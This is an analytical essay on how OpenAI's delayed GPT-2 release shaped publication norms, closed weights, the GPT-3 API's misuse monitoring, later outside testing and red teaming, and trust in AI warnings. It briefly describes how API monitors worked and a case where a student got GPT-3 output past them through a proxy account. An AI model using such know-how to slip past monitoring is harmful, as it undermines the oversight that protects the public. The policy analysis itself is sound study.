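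Google asked the Brown students to release their model quietly, which fits a fear of bad press much better than a sense of duty. If its cloud staff had thought copies of GPT-2 were dangerous, they could have refused to supply the chips. According to Gokaslan, they were worried that a newspaper would report on Google handing out "lots of dangerous compute". Five months later, Google's researchers withheld their own chatbot, so parts of the same company were treating similar risks very differently.

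NVIDIA, which sells competing chips, had a similar interest. The code it published in August 2019 made it practical to train very large models across many of its chips, and Gokaslan thought that a high school student with enough money could have used it to train something like GPT-2. Another OpenAI employee, whom Shevlane calls Robin, pointed out that a chip company gains from making training easy but gains less from publishing the trained model. NVIDIA could therefore withhold the model's weights to avoid criticism without losing much business.

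### Why a few exceptions mattered so much

Even if most developers follow a norm against releasing a certain kind of model, one developer can undermine it by publishing an equivalent that anybody can download. This weakness is unusual. A speed limit, for example, makes roads safer if most drivers obey it, even though some speed.

Suppose, with invented figures, that each developer able to build the model has a 90% chance of withholding it, and that they decide independently. With nine developers, the chance that all of them withhold it is

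0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39

If twenty developers decide independently and each is 90% likely to withhold a model, the chance that all of them withhold it is about 12%. With a hundred developers, the chance would be only about 37% even if each were 99% likely to withhold it. Decisions in 2019 were not independent, and this made universal withholding less likely, because the Grover team cited the availability of other large models when it published its own.

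Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if a norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state's support. A country that neither makes nor uses land mines is not critical to banning them. In the case of GPT-2, every group with the skill and computing power to reproduce the model, including students, was critical to a norm of delaying release. This is a good reason to judge OpenAI's influence by more than the number of companies that followed it.

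A norm of reviewing research for misuse does not have the same weakness. If half of all developers examine their models before release and fix some of the problems they find, the public gets part of the benefit whatever the other half do. OpenAI's example was more likely to be useful as a norm of review, and other institutions took it up in that form.

### From staged release to review before publication

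OpenAI needed a neutral place to discuss unreleased models with other developers. In its August 2019 follow-up, it said these conversations were awkward because they meant being candid about proprietary systems, and that it was often unclear whom to ask.

The Partnership on AI provided such a place. In March 2019, it and OpenAI organized a dinner where researchers and corporate managers discussed whether companies should check papers for malicious uses before publishing them. The guests did not agree, but one of them had recently designed the review process at a major company's laboratory, and a member of the Partnership's staff told Shevlane that this person left keen to look into adding such a check. If the laboratory added one, that would be a more direct effect than most of those in the table, but Shevlane does not report whether it did.

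Peter Eckersley, the Partnership's research director, called the staged release "a useful experiment" because the debate had shown how many details people needed to get right. In 2021 the Partnership published its general recommendations, in which delay was a minor part. It asked researchers to discuss the possible harms of their work in their papers, laboratories to review projects earlier, and conferences to consider harmful consequences as well as scientific quality.

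NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, had already told authors in 2020 to include a statement on the broader impact of their work, covering possible harms as well as benefits. It also sent some papers to ethics advisers and rejected four on ethical grounds, according to *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine learning researchers. The survey discusses GPT-2 as a prime example of the dispute over publication norms. In 2021 the conference replaced the separate statement with a checklist. By 2024 the checklist included a question about the safeguards authors had put in place when releasing models at high risk of misuse, such as pretrained language models.

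This seems to be the point where Finnemore and Sikkink would say an emerging norm becomes part of an institution's rules. It spells out what authors should do and reaches academics, whom corporate review doesn't cover. But a conference has little power over the release itself. AI researchers often put a paper online when they submit it, and rejecting the paper does not remove model weights that people have already downloaded. A required statement also shows only that authors complied, and many could have written theirs in a few minutes.

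The survey suggests that acceptance was uneven. Researchers who were familiar with AI safety, or who wanted the field to give it more priority, were more likely to favor a strong norm of review before publication. OpenAI's example may have persuaded some of them, or they may have already believed in such a norm and welcomed a prominent case.

NeurIPS might have asked about social effects even without the GPT-2 episode, because researchers were arguing about facial recognition and biased software at the same time. GPT-2 probably contributed the more specific idea that publishing a model can itself be harmful.

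### Closed weights and the problem of profit

Most of the leading American laboratories now withhold the weights of their strongest models. A defender of the GPT-2 delay could claim this as its greatest success, since withholding weights was controversial when OpenAI did it in 2019 and is now routine. The objection is that these companies make their money by selling access to the models, so they would withhold the weights even if they had never thought about misuse.

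OpenAI's later releases show how hard it is to separate safety motives from commercial ones. It began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020 without publishing the weights. When it announced GPT-4 in 2023, it also withheld the model's size and training methods, citing competition and safety. Both reasons may have been sincere, and either would have been enough for OpenAI to withhold those details.

In 2019 AI21 held back a larger model out of respect for OpenAI. By 2021, according to VentureBeat's *AI21 Labs trains a massive language model to rival OpenAI's GPT-3*, it was planning to sell access to a bigger model and challenge OpenAI's dominance of that market. AI21 did not publish its largest weights in either year, so a record of publication alone would miss the change of motive.

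Dates help separate the influence of the GPT-2 decision from the profit motive. Several developers became more restrictive in 2019, before there was much of a market for access to language models, and a few of them mentioned OpenAI. This suggests that the decision had some influence. Closed weights became the standard policy of the leading companies after 2020, when OpenAI showed that people would pay for access, as would be expected if profit was the main cause. The GPT-2 decision therefore explains the early cases better than the present practice.

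Comparing language models with other kinds of AI would also help. Suppose, again with invented figures, that companies withheld 30% of their new language models in 2018 and 70% in 2020. Over the same period, the share for equally valuable systems that had caused no such controversy, such as speech recognition, rose from 30% to 50%. General commercial pressure would then account for 20 of the 40 percentage points, and the GPT-2 episode for at most the other 20. Even 20 would be too high if language models had gained commercial value faster than the other systems.

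Better evidence would come from decisions in which caution cost money. A company might finish a model, find it dangerous and neither publish nor sell it, or its meeting records might show that staff cited GPT-2 in arguing against a profitable release. The models withheld in 2019 provide some evidence, because many were research projects with no product attached. But that also meant their developers gave up little by withholding them, so these cases cannot show how strong the norm was when it conflicted with a large profit.

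The norm and the profit motive may also have reinforced each other. Before 2019, a laboratory that published a paper without its model risked looking unscientific. OpenAI made it respectable to give safety as a reason for withholding a model, and companies that later wanted to sell access could give the same reason. If so, the delay helped change what laboratories do, though some of the change served their shareholders more than the public.

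### The opposition it strengthened

The decision also gave supporters of openness something to organize against. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, describes a split in the first reactions. People working on AI policy were largely pleased to see someone begin developing norms for risky research, even if GPT-2 was not especially risky. Many machine learning researchers saw the decision as a bid for publicity that damaged academic openness and made OpenAI's results harder to verify. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an early appeal for the full release, described the announcement as the end of OpenAI's "love affair with open source".

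Supporters of openness could point to uses that might have come sooner without the delay. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* mentions a doctor at Imperial College London who, after GPT-2's release, needed only 24 hours to adapt it to write scientific abstracts. This is a small example, but it gave critics of the delay a specific benefit to weigh against harms that had not appeared.

OpenAI's decision to withhold its training data led critics to build a public substitute that outlasted the delay and helped other people train language models for years. To train OpenGPT-2, Gokaslan and Cohen had to recreate OpenAI's unpublished collection of web pages, and they made their version, OpenWebText, public. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023) reports that people were still downloading it nearly 500,000 times a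 month in 2023.

Leahy was the most famous convert to OpenAI's norm, but his later career is harder to classify. He decided in 2019 not to break the norm, then in 2020 helped found EleutherAI, a volunteer group that wanted to build an open counterpart to GPT-3. There he helped publish larger models than the one he had held back, including GPT-J in 2021, which had 6 billion parameters, four times as many as the largest GPT-2. Leahy argued that safety researchers needed access to such models. This is consistent with his position in 2019, when he asked people to respect a researcher's wish for more time but did not promise to withhold every large model.

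By 2022, large companies were publishing big models too. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4chan* notes that Meta had released one the size of GPT-3 and Google had shared the weights of another with 1.6 trillion parameters. The commentary says that letting a few rich companies decide who can use such tools is unsustainable, although it acknowledges that Meta and Google kept most of their AI private.

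The GPT-2 delay caused only part of this. Openness was the norm in the field, and its supporters would have objected to the first prominent exception whenever it came. EleutherAI was reacting mainly to GPT-3, which OpenAI kept closed for longer and sold access to. The GPT-2 delay probably started the conflict sooner and created a few capable opponents, but commercial secrecy gave them a more lasting reason to object.

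The results today differ by norm. Review before release has become common at the leading laboratories, and some let outsiders take part. In 2024, for example, the UK government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. This resembles OpenAI's use of outside partners in 2019 more than its refusal to publish.

No general norm against publishing the weights of powerful models has taken hold. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek publish the weights of strong models, and American companies build on them. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company was relying heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Some US lawmakers regard Chinese models as a security risk, but that objection concerns the models' origin rather than the publishing of weights, which the US government's AI Action Plan encouraged in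 July 2025.

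## Judging the delay by how it prepared organizations

A laboratory can get better at handling risky models by delaying a release even if no other developer does the same, whereas a norm against publishing weights fails if too few developers follow it. OpenAI may have learned a lot from the GPT-2 delay even though Salesforce and two students at Brown released models of the same size. The relevant evidence is what OpenAI, its partners and its former staff were able to do when later models arrived.

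### What a rehearsal should leave behind

After a useful rehearsal, an organization should have:

- procedures that staff can follow even if the people who wrote them have left
- tools, such as software that spots misuse
- people who have handled a difficult release before
- outside experts who know the organization and can start work quickly
- somebody with the authority to refuse a release

None of these proves much by itself, since an organization can have a written procedure that nobody reads. The test is whether it later did something it could not have done as quickly or as well, or at all, without the practice. Suppose, with invented figures, that a laboratory needs outsiders to test a dangerous model and signs them up in three weeks because it already has a working contract. The practice gained it five weeks of testing if signing them up would otherwise have taken eight weeks, but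 almost nothing if it could have copied a rival's contract in a day.

Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, describe a four-level scale that educators use to judge training: whether people liked it, what they learned, whether they behaved differently afterward, and whether results improved. OpenAI's 2019 reports on GPT-2 are mostly about what its staff had learned. The test above concerns behavior and results, so it has to rely on later events.

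### The contracts and the four partners

GPT-2's most tangible legacy was the contract for sharing an unreleased model. According to Solaiman and colleagues' published summary, each contract listed the uses OpenAI had approved for that partner. The partner had to send OpenAI an update every four weeks and a written report at the end. Either side could withdraw with 30 days' notice. OpenAI's liability was "significantly limited", while the partner's was unlimited, a heavy burden for a university holding a model that someone might steal.

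OpenAI published a template so that other organizations could set up similar arrangements. But each contract had needed long negotiations, and Solaiman and colleagues concluded that there was no standard way to share models. The template gave lawyers a starting point and probably saved them some time.

The partnerships did affect a decision, since OpenAI cited Cornell's results when it released the largest model. The final report has appendices on the Cornell and Middlebury projects, but none on the work at Oregon or Texas.

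The partners also brought in people from outside AI. Robin, the OpenAI employee who had discussed chip companies with Shevlane, said that AI researchers could help detect machine-written text but had no idea how someone might use it to topple a government in East Africa. Disinformation experts did have an idea, so knowing whom to ask was a real gain for a company made up mainly of technical researchers.

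OpenAI had only four partners, however, and it had to approve each project. Almost all other AI researchers had to wait for the public releases. Many of them thought it was their job to find out what a model can do, and that no single team could do it. A doctoral student at Berkeley told Shevlane that he distrusted other people's claims about a model until he could test it himself. He also acknowledged that "it's too late" once everyone has the model and discovers that people can misuse it.

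Another weakness was that OpenAI chose its own examiners. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report by researchers at Stanford, warns that outside auditors may fear losing early access if they publish unflattering results. It proposes that a neutral board choose who gets a model during a staged release. OpenAI's contract partly addressed this problem by letting the company block a paper only on safety grounds, but OpenAI could still leave a troublesome partner out of the next project.

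### The lessons in the final report

Solaiman and colleagues recommended that developers build frameworks for weighing the benefits and harms of a release, better arrangements for outsiders to study risks, and channels for laboratories to discuss unpublished work. Without such channels, OpenAI had been largely unable to find out how far other groups had got with copying GPT-2, although its whole strategy depended on that.

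They were most specific about how to share models. Negotiating each agreement separately would not work for dozens of partners, so they suggested vetting researchers once and then giving them access to several models, much as geneticists do with sensitive data. They also worried that rushing into private sharing would favor researchers who already had money and connections.

Security was harder, because every additional partner might leak the model. If each had a 2% chance of doing so (an invented figure), the total risk would be about 8% with four partners and about 45% with thirty. Rowan Zellers accepted something like the larger risk when he sent Grover to more than 30 teams, while OpenAI accepted less risk and got less research.

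OpenAI had already tried to avoid this dilemma by giving some partners a "secure sampling interface", which let them generate text with the larger models without having a copy.

### GPT-3 and the "unfinished business"

OpenAI's next language model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as the largest GPT-2. It could often do a new task after reading a description and a few examples. OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020 but did not release the weights. In June it began offering the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Customers sent text to OpenAI's servers and received GPT-3's continuation. Robin told Shevlane that the API was a way of following up on "some unfinished business from GPT-2".

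The API let OpenAI distinguish between uses of the same model, which it could not do with staged release. A smaller GPT-2 was worse at both propaganda and correcting grammar. With GPT-3, OpenAI could allow a grammar checker and refuse a program that posted automatically on social media. Developers had to submit their products for approval before launch, and staff sometimes asked for a test account and tried to misuse the product.

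OpenAI could also see what people were doing with GPT-3, because the text passed through its own computers. In 2019 it had searched forums for signs of misuse. By March 2021 GPT-3 was writing about 4.5 billion words a day, too many for people to read, so OpenAI built software to flag certain kinds of content. One tool looked for political text, in case someone used GPT-3 to write propaganda for a US presidential election.

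Most importantly, OpenAI could still change how GPT-3 was used after releasing it. In April 2021 its monitoring found that some players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, were generating sexual stories about children. OpenAI asked the game's makers to add a filter. Users complained that the filter flagged harmless phrases such as "8-year-old laptop", and it raised privacy concerns. But OpenAI could not have demanded any filter if the makers had held their own copy of the weights.

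The API also made research access safer, since scientists could study GPT-3's answers without being able to leak the model. Connor Leahy was not satisfied, because he wanted researchers to be able to look inside the model and work out how it functioned.

Monitoring also missed some deception. In the summer of 2020 Liam Porr, a Berkeley undergraduate without access to the API, persuaded a doctoral student to run his requests. For two weeks he posted roughly one GPT-3 self-help article a day and pretended a person had written them. One reached the top of Hacker News, a popular technology forum. OpenAI did not intervene, and Porr stopped because he had made his point. The articles looked innocent, and OpenAI could not see where he was posting them.

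The API also worked better than the GPT-2 delay because GPT-3 was much harder to copy, which would have protected a laboratory with no experience of staged release just as well. People could download a model similar to GPT-2 after four to seven months, but in February 2022 the largest version of GPT-3 that Leahy's group had published was still only about one-ninth the size of the original.

### Whether OpenAI would have sold access anyway

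OpenAI might have built the API even if nobody there had worried about misuse, because a company that wants to charge for a model has to stop people from downloading it free. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and other companies were already selling AI through APIs. Cameron, the senior staff member, said the API began around January 2020 as a way for colleagues to experiment with large models. They soon noticed it might make a good product. He acknowledged "a slight incentive to try and make some money", partly to please Microsoft.

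This explanation is convincing for the API but less so for the rules. OpenAI turned away some paying customers, reviewed applications by hand and built a detector for political propaganda. A purely commercial company might have done some of this to protect its reputation. But election propaganda was one of the main worries about GPT-2, and the same policy team had spent 2019 studying it. Even without the GPT-2 episode, OpenAI would probably have sold access to GPT-3, though perhaps with fewer controls at the start.

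OpenAI more clearly reused what it had practiced when it released CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, in stages in 2021. Robin said the reasons were basically the same as for GPT-2. OpenAI had worried about surveillance, but people found they could use CLIP to steer programs that generate pictures. That use had not been high on the staff's list, and it influenced their later thinking. It is harder to explain the staged release as a way to increase sales, because OpenAI was giving the model away.

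Some of the practice was useful to other companies. Cohere and AI21 also began selling access to language models under rules much like OpenAI's. In AI21's terms of use, the company's own name linked to OpenAI's Charter, apparently because someone had copied the text. In June 2022 the three companies jointly published OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models*, which recommends that developers disclose what they learn about misuse. AI21 and Cohere could therefore get written procedures without a practice run of their own, so those procedures are a weaker reason to hold one than experience, which is harder to copy.

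The GPT-2 delay did little to establish anyone's authority to block a release. By Cameron's account, release decisions grew out of many employees trying a model and discussing what they saw. That is a good way to notice a danger, but it doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. The API reviewers could refuse a customer's application, which is a narrower power than refusing to launch GPT-3. OpenAI didn't give its board a formal right to overrule management on dangerous models until December 2023, and that change is hard to trace to the GPT-2 delay.

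### Ready for the wrong threats

In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI reviewed its first two years of running the API. Two of the paper's authors, Miles Brundage and Gretchen Krueger, had also worked on the GPT-2 report. OpenAI had stopped hundreds of people who were trying to misuse GPT-3. But it had first designed its rules and detection systems around threats it expected, such as misleading political content, and much of the misuse was different. People used GPT-3 to advertise dubious medical products and to act out racist fantasies.

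One of OpenAI's safeguards limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at once, because past influence campaigns had employed people to write long misleading articles. When OpenAI let a small number of customers generate longer text, it found that the limit had made little difference to rule-breaking. It came to think that short posts could be the greater risk, because they can make misleading material look popular. The partners' research in 2019 may have reinforced the mistaken focus on long text, since Cornell had tested whole news stories.

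OpenAI had foreseen some of this. Its February 2019 list of possible misuses included spam, but the company gave it too little weight. The racist roleplaying was harder to predict from GPT-2, which could not reliably stay in character.

Solaiman and colleagues were right about another danger, warning in 2019 that a simple public interface for generating text would help people without technical skills misuse language models. When OpenAI launched such an interface the next year, its precautions fit that warning well. It used a waiting list, limited volume and reviewed each application.

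The 2022 review also acknowledges that OpenAI at first thought of GPT-3 as an internal research project, and so filtered toxic material out of the training data less thoroughly than it might have. The company's experience with GPT-2 should have helped it avoid this, but its staff had spent nine months practicing how to release a model rather than how to make one safer to release.

These errors are good evidence that the rehearsal influenced OpenAI. Many companies would have built an API to make money, but few would have capped the length of its answers for fear of propaganda. But that influence included mistaken guesses. OpenAI recovered partly because it could later watch real use and revise its rules, which it could do only crudely in 2019.

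OpenAI goes further and says that deployment taught it far more about misuse than research alone could have. If so, supervised access to GPT-2 would have been better preparation than withholding it for nine months. OpenAI had a commercial reason to believe this, but the medical spam supports the claim, since nobody seems to have predicted how common such misuse would be.

### What emergency exercises achieve

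Hospitals and governments rehearse for disasters far more often than AI companies do, so their record gives some idea of what to expect from preparation. There is surprisingly little evidence that it improves responses. *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems’ Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* puts US spending on health security since 2002 at well over $20 billion, but finds mostly anecdotal evidence that responses improved. Large emergencies are too rare for researchers to compare many prepared and unprepared places. *Developing and psychometric testing of the evaluation tool for disaster exercises* describes a review of 123 papers on health exercises, of which only ten reported an evaluation.

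Most evaluations measure only what participants learned. One study in *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises* tested people's knowledge before and after training and scored them with a checklist during a drill. Such tests can show that people learned something from the training, but not that anyone used it in a disaster.

Skryabina and colleagues had a rare chance to study a real attack that followed emergency exercises. In March 2017, health services in Manchester held two exercises. Elsa was a tabletop discussion, and Socrates was a real-time simulation of a suicide bombing and gun attack at the city's airport, with 187 imaginary casualties. On 22 May, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and more than 100 others needed treatment.

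The researchers surveyed 86 staff, nearly all of whom had responded to the Manchester bombing, and interviewed 21. Those who had taken part in an exercise rated their own training 3.61 on average, compared with 3.06 among the others, a statistically significant difference. But the two groups hardly differed in how clear they were about their roles or how well they thought they had performed. Of the 28 people who had attended Socrates, 24 said it had helped them respond, while only five of the 13 who had attended Elsa said the same of the exercises.

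The interviews contain more specific evidence. Both exercises had tested a new plan for dividing casualties among hospitals. The plan was still unfinished in May, but managers chose to use it that night because Socrates had given them confidence in it. With it, ambulance controllers did not have to telephone each hospital to ask how many patients it could take. One consultant said the exercise had taught them to keep operating rooms free for head injuries. People did these things differently because they had practiced, which is what the test for a rehearsal requires.

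Skryabina and colleagues used what staff said about themselves, although they call this evidence "objective". Staff who found the exercises useful may have been more willing to answer. Some of the researchers also worked for Public Health England, which had helped with the exercises. But the survey may understate the benefit, because people who had missed the exercises relied on colleagues who had attended.

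Two of the findings weaken the case for seeing GPT-2 as a rehearsal. The Manchester exercises closely resembled the attack and took place two months before it. One member of staff panicked at first, then found a card listing the right actions and "fell into training mode", but doubted this would have happened if the attack had come six months after the exercise. By comparison, OpenAI launched the API seven months after the last GPT-2 release and GPT-4 more than three years after it.

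Exercises also seem better at building relationships than at exposing weaknesses. In *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, countries that had practiced together reported a better response to the 2009 flu pandemic, but participants rated exercises lowest for identifying important gaps. The GPT-2 delay fits this pattern. It introduced OpenAI to people who studied disinformation and terrorism but did not reveal that medical spam would be a bigger problem than fake news.

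### Whether the preparation lasted

OpenAI continued outside testing for some years and expanded it. After GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, the company spent more than six months testing and adjusting it before the public release. More than 50 outside experts took part, compared with four partner organizations for GPT-2. The experts did not need the model's weights, so OpenAI could involve many more people without risking the kind of leak it had worried about in 2019.

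By 2025, testers had less time to evaluate new models. The Financial Times reported that April that some would get less than a week with o3, OpenAI's new reasoning model. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

That reply has some merit, since a few days of automated tests may reveal more than a month did in 2019, when OpenAI was still negotiating contracts. Testing also took up less than the full nine months of the GPT-2 delay, because the company only began forming its partnerships in the spring. But people design automated tests to find problems they have already thought of. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, which Irene Solaiman wrote after leaving OpenAI, says that serious research on a system's social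 effects takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, to embed assessors in the company. The groups publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Its 2019 partners needed written approval to publish at all. This looks like progress toward making auditors less dependent on the company they audit, but it came seven years after GPT-2, and by then OpenAI had many other reasons to do it.

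Most of the people who gained this experience took it to other organizations. Jack Clark and Amanda Askell, who had worked on the GPT-2 report, moved to Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, co-wrote the GPT-2 paper. Solaiman went to Hugging Face, while Brundage stayed at OpenAI until 2024.

At Anthropic, Askell helped write *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), a paper on deliberately trying to make a model behave badly. The team published its instructions and methods in detail, hoping that other laboratories would develop shared standards. This resembles OpenAI's decision to publish its template contract. Anthropic also delayed the release of the first version of Claude in 2022, keeping it for safety research, and restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

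These decisions may not have resulted from the GPT-2 rehearsal. The people who went to Anthropic already favored caution in 2019, and may have withheld GPT-2 and the first Claude for the same reason. Showing that practice mattered would require evidence that they did something better because of it, such as finding testers faster or avoiding an error they had made before. The public record has little such evidence. It does show that the benefit of a rehearsal can go to a competitor, so a company deciding whether to hold one might undervalue it.

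### When the drill ends without a fire

A delay meant as practice could also weaken support for future delays. If a laboratory delays a model and finds almost no misuse, its staff may conclude that the delay wasted time. Those who argued for it would then lose influence, and those who want to release the next model sooner could cite it as an example. OpenAI now describes its caution over GPT-2 as practice for a sudden leap in AI that it no longer expects.

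Some of OpenAI's staff feared what GPT-2 would do, so when little happened, they learned something about the danger and had good reason to worry less about similar models. The usual answer, that nobody concludes from a fire drill that buildings don't burn, doesn't apply to them because people in a drill know there is no fire.

A better answer is to separate that lesson from how well the organization coped. After the GPT-2 delay, OpenAI knew that its contracting was slow, that its monitoring could not detect skilled attackers and that it had no good way to ask other laboratories about their plans. This would have been just as true if someone had misused the model. A laboratory that records such findings has reasons to prepare better next time, even if it also decides that it overestimated the risk.

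OpenAI's behavior in the next few years fits this answer better than the objection. It put more controls on GPT-3 than on GPT-2, and it had far more outsiders test GPT-4. When it ended the waiting list for the API, it said it had become more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse, not that misuse was unlikely. The shorter tests of 2025 do fit the objection. But by then OpenAI faced strong competition and had launched many models without a disaster, so its staff had much more recent reasons than GPT-2 to think they could hurry.

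## Whether a false alarm weakens later warnings

People outside OpenAI also noticed that little harm came of GPT-2, and some concluded that AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their products. If that leads them to ignore a warning they should heed, the delay had a cost that its defenders have left out. The objection rests on four premises:

1. OpenAI presented GPT-2 as dangerous.
2. No serious harm followed when it released the model.
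3. People therefore take later warnings about AI less seriously.
4. That loss outweighs whatever the delay did for norms or practice.

The second premise is reasonably secure, at least for observable harm. The first is true of what most people heard, though not of what OpenAI wrote. Someone who saw only the words "too dangerous to release", and then heard of no disaster, will remember a failed prediction, so the careful wording of the original post does little to protect trust. Most of the dispute is about whether, and how much, people discount later warnings.

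### The complaint in 2019

Researchers began objecting within days of the GPT-2 announcement, before anyone knew how the model would turn out. Many worried that one careless group could damage public trust in AI research for the whole field. One wrote on Twitter that overstating what AI can do is like running up credit card debt that the industry will eventually have to repay. They had reason to worry, because AI had already been through "winters", when funding dried up after big promises failed. Another researcher warned in 2020 that if the field raised fears of human-level AI after every breakthrough, people would stop taking it seriously.

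OpenAI's press briefing made the resentment worse. The company emailed selected journalists who had agreed not to publish before a set time, which The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* describes as normal practice. But some of those journalists could try the large model, while researchers could not. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained that OpenAI "intentionally blew it up". The EFF made the more useful point that nobody outside the company could say how advanced or frightening the model was. One newspaper told readers to brace for the robot apocalypse, and the specialists who might have corrected it could not test the large model.

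Others, including François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, called the decision a fear-mongering publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat's *AI Weekly*. Zachary Lipton, a machine learning researcher, pointed out in a blog post carried by Zeus News that the big news stories appeared at the same time as OpenAI's announcement. He thought OpenAI had a history of using its blog to win outsize attention for immature work, but he also found it plausible that its staff were sincerely worried.

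OpenAI did have something to gain, since it was raising money at the time. Lowe (2019), in *OpenAI’s GPT-2*, set out the case for suspicion, then asked how anyone could know that OpenAI wasn't mainly after influence and money, and answered "we don't". Lowe trusted the staff because he had interned there and knew many of them, but people who don't know the staff can't rely on that.

The record makes it hard to believe that OpenAI wanted only publicity. Cameron and his colleagues were worried about the model's fake news before OpenAI had an announcement to promote. Howard, who did not work at OpenAI and had been warning about the misuse of such models for some time, was sure that people would use this one maliciously. OpenAI clearly did seek attention and plan for it. But an attempt to set a norm needs an audience, so it looks much like an advertising campaign from outside. A laboratory that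 withholds a model to set a norm should therefore expect to be accused of seeking publicity, even if it is sincere.

### The GPT-2 story returns in 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic said it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos, widely available yet, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Critics soon brought up GPT-2. *The AI Mythos* (Naureckas, 2026) quotes Brian Phillips of The Ringer, who described calling a model "too dangerous to release to the public" as a move the industry had made before.

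About two months after the warning, Anthropic added safeguards and put the model on sale. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, pointed out that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark had helped write the GPT-2 announcement before they moved to Anthropic. He accused them of repeating the same tactic, "Scare, hype, release," for seven years.

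He is right about the names, but he wrongly attributes the phrase "too dangerous to release" to the 2019 announcement. Commentators have also attributed near-quotations to Dario Amodei. *Mythical monster* (2026), an article from The Economist, says he insisted in 2019 that the world needed time to prepare, but this is the magazine's paraphrase. The closest statement in the announcement, which Amodei wrote with six others, is that OpenAI hoped to give "the AI community more time to have a discussion", a much weaker claim than that the world was unready.

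The pattern Marcus describes is also weaker evidence than he suggests. A temporary delay is supposed to end in a release, so the release doesn't show that the warning was false. Whether it was false depends on what changed during the delay, and Marcus mentions added safeguards, although he doesn't think much of them.

These articles show that the GPT-2 story gives skeptics a convenient argument, but they are weaker evidence that it made anyone skeptical. One commenter in a June 2026 Hacker News discussion distrusted Anthropic's warning about Mythos for reasons other than GPT-2. This person thought the caution over GPT-2 had been fairer, because in 2019 nobody knew what good text generation would do. Marcus's main complaint was that so many people, including a New York Times columnist, had believed Anthropic. If GPT-2 had badly damaged the credibility of such warnings, fewer people would have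 believed this one.

*Mythical monster* opens by recalling GPT-2 and advises readers to take a company's claims about its own model with a pinch of salt. It then concludes that "this time, he might be right", because the flaws Anthropic said the model had found were grave and other companies, including Anthropic's competitor Google, were willing to join an effort to fix such flaws. In this case, the earlier alarm seems to have made the writer look for evidence beyond the company's word, which is sensible and much less harmful than ignoring the warning.

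### Research on warnings about the weather

Researchers have studied false alarms most closely in weather forecasting. About 70% of US tornado warnings are false alarms, according to The Weather Network's *Why people ignore severe weather warnings (or do they?)*.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) provides the best-known evidence that false alarms do harm. It compares tornado casualties in different parts of the United States from 1986 to 2004, allowing for other differences between the storms. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation (roughly the typical variation between places) higher, tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more. The effect is large, though places with many false alarms may differ in ways the analysis missed.

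Other field evidence is mixed. Surveys suggest that people respond less to tornado warnings in counties with more false alarms, but that residents' estimates of the local false alarm rate don't match the official rate. In Carnation, Washington, where a faulty dam alarm has sounded repeatedly, the mayor now drives to the evacuation site and finds that "nobody's coming up", according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*. For hurricanes, however, LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, cites an analysis of past evacuations which found that most people who leave home unnecessarily will leave again the next time.

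LeClerc and his supervisor, Susan Joslyn, tested the effect in a controlled experiment, analyzing the choices of 354 University of Washington students who played the manager of a road maintenance company. On each of 60 nights, a student saw a temperature forecast and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000, and failing to salt on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. A computer aid gave advice, using a different threshold for each group. Half the students with the aid also saw the chance of freezing. The students rated their trust from 1 to 6.

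| Aid advised salt if the chance of freezing was at least | Nights it advised salt | False alarms | Freezing nights it missed | Trust, advice only | Trust, chance also shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 2.69 | 2.77 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 2.57 | 2.94 |

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) conclude that very high and very low rates of false alarms both lead to worse decisions. Students who received a warning almost every night trusted the aid least and made the worst decisions. Among students who saw only the aid's advice, modestly reducing false alarms by raising the warning threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to trust, decisions or how often they followed the advice. At 40%, students followed the advice less, perhaps because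 the aid had failed to warn them of most freezing nights.

The experiment therefore supports part of the objection to the GPT-2 delay. False alarms reduce trust, but someone who warns only when nearly certain will miss real dangers, which can also reduce trust. If OpenAI had published GPT-2 in full and a major fraud had followed, people would have had reason to doubt its next assurance that a model was safe.

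### Warnings from companies that profit from attention

The students in the salting game lost $1,000 each time they obeyed a false alarm. In an earlier version of the game, they followed the aid for only three nights on average before giving up on it. The alarm over GPT-2 put almost no burden on the public, since OpenAI asked ordinary readers only to be more skeptical of what they found online. It did burden researchers who wanted the weights, and many of them were angry. This suggests that trust fell more among AI researchers than among the public, and a publication norm depends most on researchers' cooperation.

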